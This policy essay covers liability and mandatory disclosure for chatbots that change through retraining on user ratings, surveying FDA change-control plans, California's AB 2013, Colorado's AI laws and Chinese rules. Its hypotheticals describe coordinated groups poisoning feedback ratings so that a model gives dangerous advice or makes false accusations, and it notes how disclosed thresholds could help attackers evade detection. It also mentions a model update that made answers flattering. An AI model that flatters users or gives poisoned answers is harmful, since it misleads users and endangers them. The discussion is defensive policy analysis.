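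In the invented case, the developer's test costs $20,000 a year and protects the customers of every company that uses the assistant. If 100 companies each paid $5,000 for their own filter, they would spend $500,000 for the same protection. The 300 users could have avoided the harm at no cost, but the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter people who expect to remain anonymous and have no money to lose. Of the parties that the law can reliably influence, the developer can therefore prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

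Another 2026 model bill from the Future of Life Institute applies a related idea. It would make developers pay for catastrophic harm without proof of negligence, so that the cost falls on "the parties whose activity creates the risk". The bill presumably would not cover an injury to one child, but its reasoning does not depend on the size of the harm.

The argument gives a different result for the shop. A developer cannot cheaply check every claim about every business before release, while the shopkeeper knows at once that the accusation is false. Once he complains, the developer can cheaply investigate and block the answer. It would make sense to hold the developer liable for the poisonous mixture from the day of release, but for the accusation only from the day it knew or should have known about it. German courts have suggested a similar rule for false statements.

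The main objection to making developers liable is that the cheapest way to avoid liability may not be the best for the public. A developer could stop learning from ratings, or have its assistant refuse to discuss cleaning products and small businesses, instead of testing the assistant better. It could also discard every unusual cluster of ratings, including those from unpaid workers or from customers warning about a real danger. The developer would pay for every injury that followed from feedback but gain only part of the benefit when feedback corrected a mistake for millions of people.

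A negligence rule reduces this problem, because a developer that takes reasonable precautions owes nothing for the harm that remains. The cost then falls on the child, and her family must prove what a reasonable developer would have done. For physical injuries, the EU puts that cost on the manufacturer, which can spread it over all its customers.

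## Should developers have to disclose how models change?

Someone harmed by a retrained chatbot will struggle to prove a claim without knowing whether and when the model changed. There is a good case for requiring developers to announce the changes that matter to users and keep records of the rest, but not to publish full details of how they made every update. No existing rule in the EU, the United States or China appears to require this for ordinary chatbots. California requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but the summary need not describe how the model's behaviour changed. From January 2027, Colorado will require notice of changes in behaviour, but only for systems that help make decisions such as who gets a job, a loan or a home.

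### Who would use the information

The usual argument for disclosure is that it lets people choose. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues that the companies building these systems should not also decide what the public learns about them. If a chatbot had become worse at housing law, a tenant who knew this could check its answer about notice periods elsewhere. But consumers usually can't keep the old version, so a notice only lets them be more careful or stop using the chatbot.

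Businesses need disclosure for practical reasons. A bank that tested its chatbot in March needs to know if the underlying model changed in April, because the test results may not apply to the new version. Some developers let business customers keep using a version fixed at a certain date for a while, which gives them time to test the new one. Notice of changes would also help a hospital where an update to one system distorts the readings of another.

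Researchers need to know which version of a model they are studying. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether numbers were prime, and at first reported that accuracy had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version had almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always "not prime", so the model's default answer had changed, probably without any loss of skill. Outsiders could work this out because OpenAI offered both versions under dated names, but they could not tell what in the training had caused the change.

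Stored records matter more to injured people than public notices do. The new EU product liability rules let a court order a developer to hand over evidence, but only evidence it still has. Requiring developers to keep each version's weights, test results and ratings would preserve that evidence, and a victim's lawyer could use a public list of versions to identify which one to ask for.

### Objections and replies

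A detailed notice could help the next group that wants to shift a model. If the developer announces what share of ratings it trains on, the group can estimate how many to submit. If it also announces how many ratings will get an account flagged, the group can keep every account just below that number. Developers should be allowed to keep such details confidential. But attackers can already find out whether a chatbot's answers have changed by asking it questions, so announcing the change reveals little.

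Companies also want to protect their trade secrets. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports xAI's argument that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. This is a reasonable argument for keeping data and reward design secret, but a much weaker one for hiding changes in behaviour, which rivals can measure by using the product. Some companies already disclose more than they must. Meta's researchers published the exact weights they gave to users' heart reactions, and Cursor disclosed how often it retrains.

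Another objection is that people don't read notices. Those who ignore a 20-minute privacy policy will probably ignore a list of model updates too, which makes informed choice the weakest of the four arguments for disclosure. The other three hold even if only a few people read the list, such as the bank's engineers, a researcher, a journalist or a lawyer. A short message inside the chat would reach more people, if the developer sent one only when something important had changed.

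Finally, some models change too often for anyone to explain every update. At one release every five hours, Cursor could put out 1,752 versions a year. Software can record the date and name of each version, and the developer can explain only the changes that pass a threshold. The developer should compare each new version with the last one it told users about, because otherwise many small changes could add up without any one passing the threshold.

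### Approving changes in advance: medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already deals with software that changes often. A company that wants to sell an AI medical device can include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application. Under the FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan has three parts: a description of the intended changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

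The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises the plan, the company can make the listed updates without a new submission, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains. The company must still follow the plan's steps for data, training, testing and release. A change that is not in the plan, or that fails the plan's acceptance criteria, needs a new submission. The guidance does not bind companies, though the FDA's power to authorise plans comes from a statute.

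A hypothetical program flags possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan allows retraining on images from new scanner models, as long as the program still catches at least 95% of strokes and wrongly flags no more than 10% of healthy patients. A retrained version that catches 96% and wrongly flags 8% can go to hospitals at once, but one that catches 93% cannot, even if it is better in other ways.

Users learn about the plan from the device's labelling. According to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024), which describes an earlier version of the guidance, the labelling should say that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan. Users then know that updates may alter the device's performance, inputs or use. As the company makes changes, it should update the labelling to describe what it changed, how it made the changes and how it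 will inform users. For stroke software, the users are hospital staff, so patients may never learn about the plan or the changes.

The FDA's approach answers the complaint about frequent updates well, since one review can cover many of them, but it would be hard to extend to a general chatbot. The maker of stroke software knows what the program is for and can measure whether it still works, whereas no plan could list everything people ask a chatbot. A plan could still require every new version to pass fixed tests for flattery or dangerous household advice, though those tests would not catch a false accusation against one shop.

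### Describing the data: California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train generative AI systems that are available to Californians, including free ones. It covers systems released since the start of 2022, with exceptions for some security, aviation and defence systems. The summary must address 12 topics, among them:

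- who owns or supplied the datasets
- roughly how many data points they contain
- whether they include personal information
- whether and why the developer cleaned or processed the data
- when the developer collected the data, and whether it is still collecting

The law treats some retraining much like the release of a new system. If an update materially changes how a system works or performs, including through retraining or fine-tuning, the developer must post the documentation before releasing it. This is much faster than the EU's training summary, which is updated every six months. The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flattering would probably have required this documentation if the law had applied then.

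But no one would have learned about the flattery from the summary. AB 2013 requires developers to describe their training data, so OpenAI could have complied by listing users' feedback as a source, without saying how heavily it counted in training or how it affected the answers. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's actual summary groups the data for all its systems into broad categories, such as public material, partnerships, users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Such a description could stay the same through many rounds of retraining.

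AB 2013 also contains no penalties of its own. Popular AI notes that a legislative analysis identified California's general law against unfair competition as the likely way to enforce it.

xAI sued to block the law in late December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint, which calls AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI argues that the law forces it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, takes its property without compensation and is too vague. California replies that the summaries are factual statements about a product, and that xAI has not identified any particular secret it would have to reveal.

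On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, which the First Amendment protects less than other speech, and found that xAI had not shown it would probably win. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

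The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and AB 2013 remains in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so even a ruling for xAI would leave the main constitutional questions open.

Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls the law "modest on its face" but considers the case worth following for its constitutional arguments, which could also affect a future law on disclosing model changes. American courts more readily uphold a duty to state plain facts about a product than a duty to express a contested opinion. A state could therefore more safely require a developer to publish test scores than to announce that its chatbot had become politically biased.

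### Notice of changes: Colorado

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), a broad AI law, addressed continued learning directly. It counted a deliberate change that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination as an "intentional and substantial modification". After such a change, the developer would have had 90 days to update its public statement about its systems, and the deployer would have had 90 days to reassess the system's impact.

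Colorado's 2024 law made an exception for systems that continued to learn after release. A change from this learning did not count if the deployer, or a contractor, had predetermined it in the first impact assessment and the technical documentation included it. The EU AI Act has a similar exception, but it relies on the provider to plan the changes. Colorado would have relied on the deployer, which often knows much less about how the model learns. The deployer would still have had to repeat its assessment every year.

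None of this took effect. Some industry groups said the costs would fall hardest on small businesses, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Colorado Revises Its AI Act*, and xAI challenged the law in court. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May.

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the duty to prevent discrimination and the exception for continued learning. It will apply to decisions from 1 January 2027. It is in some ways the better law for disclosure. The developer must notify every deployer of a "material update" within a reasonable time. Such updates include a change to a model's parameters (its weights) if the developer knows, or reasonably should know, that the change is likely to affect the system's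 output or performance in a way that matters for its intended use. Public release notes are enough if the developer also tells each deployer directly that it has published them.

If the vendor of the recruitment tool that learned to favour "stock stewardship" had tested the retrained version and seen the rankings shift, it would have to tell the retail chain. Without testing, the vendor could say it didn't know, and a regulator would have to argue that it should have known. The law creates some pressure to test but does not specify what to test for.

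The chain must also tell a rejected applicant, within 30 days of the decision, what role the tool played and how to request more information, including the version number if there is one. The vendor must keep version names, change logs and notices for at least three years. Those records could show that the tool changed between two rounds of hiring, but not that applicants acting together caused the change.

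General chatbots mostly fall outside the law if nobody markets or configures them for such decisions and their terms prohibit that use. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, usually after giving the company 60 days to correct a violation. People can still sue under other existing laws.

Colorado was still writing the detailed rules in the autumn. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties under them, and noted that the state had published no estimate of the costs. The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations asked for stronger rules. The state has promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", which should make the first year easier for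 a company that is late with a notice.

### China and the US Congress

China's rules deal mainly with permission to use people's data. Its Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require consent or another legal ground for training on personal information. Under a 2024 technical standard, which became a recommended national standard in November 2025, developers that train on users' input should keep a record of users' permission and let them turn off this use of their input within about four clicks of the main screen. In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed stricter rules for human-like companion chatbots that would require companies to get separate consent to train on users' conversations.

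Under the same standard, developers are to repeat their safety assessment after an important model update, and the Interim Measures let regulators demand an explanation of the training data and algorithms. The state can therefore learn a good deal about how a model has changed, but neither document appears to give the public a similar right.

In the United States, no federal law requires chatbot developers to announce updates. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which Representatives Anna Eshoo and Don Beyer introduced in December 2023, would have led to rules on publishing a model's version, release date and past changes. It lapsed when that Congress ended. The pending AI LEAD Act would create an indirect duty to disclose, because its failure-to-warn claim might cover a danger introduced by retraining. The draft SAFE AI Act and the other recent proposals for advanced models focus on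 more dramatic risks than a chatbot that has become too flattering.

### Four ways to disclose a change

Legislators could choose among four designs, or combine them:

| Design | Audience | Timing | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public change log | Everyone | At every release | Low for dates and version names, high if staff explain each update | Important changes get lost among trivial ones |
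| Notice of material changes only | Users and business customers | Before release, or promptly after discovering an unexpected change | Regular testing | The developer misses a change, or decides that it isn't material |
| Confidential file | Regulators, and courts when they order it | Continuous | Storage, security and staff | Nobody looks until someone is hurt, and private chats could leak |
| Access for researchers | Approved outsiders | After an application, perhaps months later | Secure access to old versions | Slow results, leaks and favouritism in choosing researchers |

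A notice of material changes needs a workable definition of "material". The developer could run the same kind of test on each version and report any difference above a fixed size, but small tests produce misleading differences by chance. If two equally good versions each answer *n* randomly chosen questions, and each gets a share *p* right, the typical chance difference between their scores (the standard error) is:

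√(2p(1 − p) / n)

If two versions of a model each answer 90% of 1,000 questions correctly, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 1.3 percentage points, so a two-point gap would be weak evidence of a real change. With 10,000 questions, the standard error is 0.4 points, and the same gap would be hard to explain by chance. A rule should therefore specify the size of the test as well as the threshold. It should also have an outside body choose some of the questions, because a developer could otherwise avoid reporting flattery by not testing for it.

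The confidential file may cost less than developers fear. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte at one byte per weight. If archive storage costs a dollar per terabyte per month, a company that made 1,752 versions could store them all for about $21,000 a year. Keeping the training conversations is harder to justify, because users may have asked the company to delete them. As a compromise, the company could keep the ratings and the rated answers under coded account names and delete the rest of each chat. This would preserve much of the evidence of a coordinated campaign, although someone might still be identifiable from an answer.

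Access for researchers would work best as a check on the other three. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study serious risks to society. A similar scheme for chatbots could let researchers test an old version after a suspicious change, without giving them a copy of its weights.

For an ordinary chatbot, the best combination is probably a bare public list of versions, a notice when a change is material, and a confidential file supporting both. The list takes little effort to maintain and gives everyone the same names and dates to refer to. The notice reaches the people who can act on it. The file keeps details that would help attackers or rivals out of public view but available to a court.

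### A sample change-log entry

Suppose the household assistant that recommended a poisonous mixture in April 2027 gets a corrected version in May. The developer could publish this entry:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 1.4, released 10 May 2027. Replaces 1.3, released 12 April |
| What changed | The model's weights. Its standing instructions and search tools are the same |
| Users' data | Ratings and conversations from March and April, where users allowed training. Ratings supplied between 10% and 25% of the reward, less than in 1.3 |
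| Measured effects | Correct answers on 10,000 household questions rose from 91.0% to 92.1%. Refusals of safe questions rose from 3.0% to 4.2% |
| Safety correction | Version 1.3 sometimes suggested mixing cleaning products that produce a poisonous gas. Do not follow any such advice you have saved |
| Other correction | Version 1.3 made false claims about a local business. We have contacted the business |
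| Suspected cause | Misleading ratings from a coordinated group, which we have removed from the training data |
| Records | We are keeping both versions and their test results. Report harm through the complaints page |

A father who had saved the cleaning advice would learn that it was dangerous, and the supermarket chain would know to test the assistant again. The shopkeeper would have a version number and a date to give his lawyer. The entry doesn't name his shop, so it doesn't spread the accusation further.

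It also leaves out how many accounts took part, how the developer found them and what share of all ratings it uses. Those figures belong in the confidential file because they would help a new group decide how many ratings to send and how to avoid detection. The range for the weight of ratings is less risky because it shows roughly how much influence users have but doesn't reveal how many ratings will get past the filter.

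The developer's lawyers would probably object to the line about the suspected cause, because the injured child's family could quote it in court. American evidence rules generally stop people from using a later repair as proof of negligence, but courts often do not extend that protection to a written account of what went wrong. A law could deal with this by requiring the safety warning immediately but letting the developer send its analysis of the cause to the regulator first.
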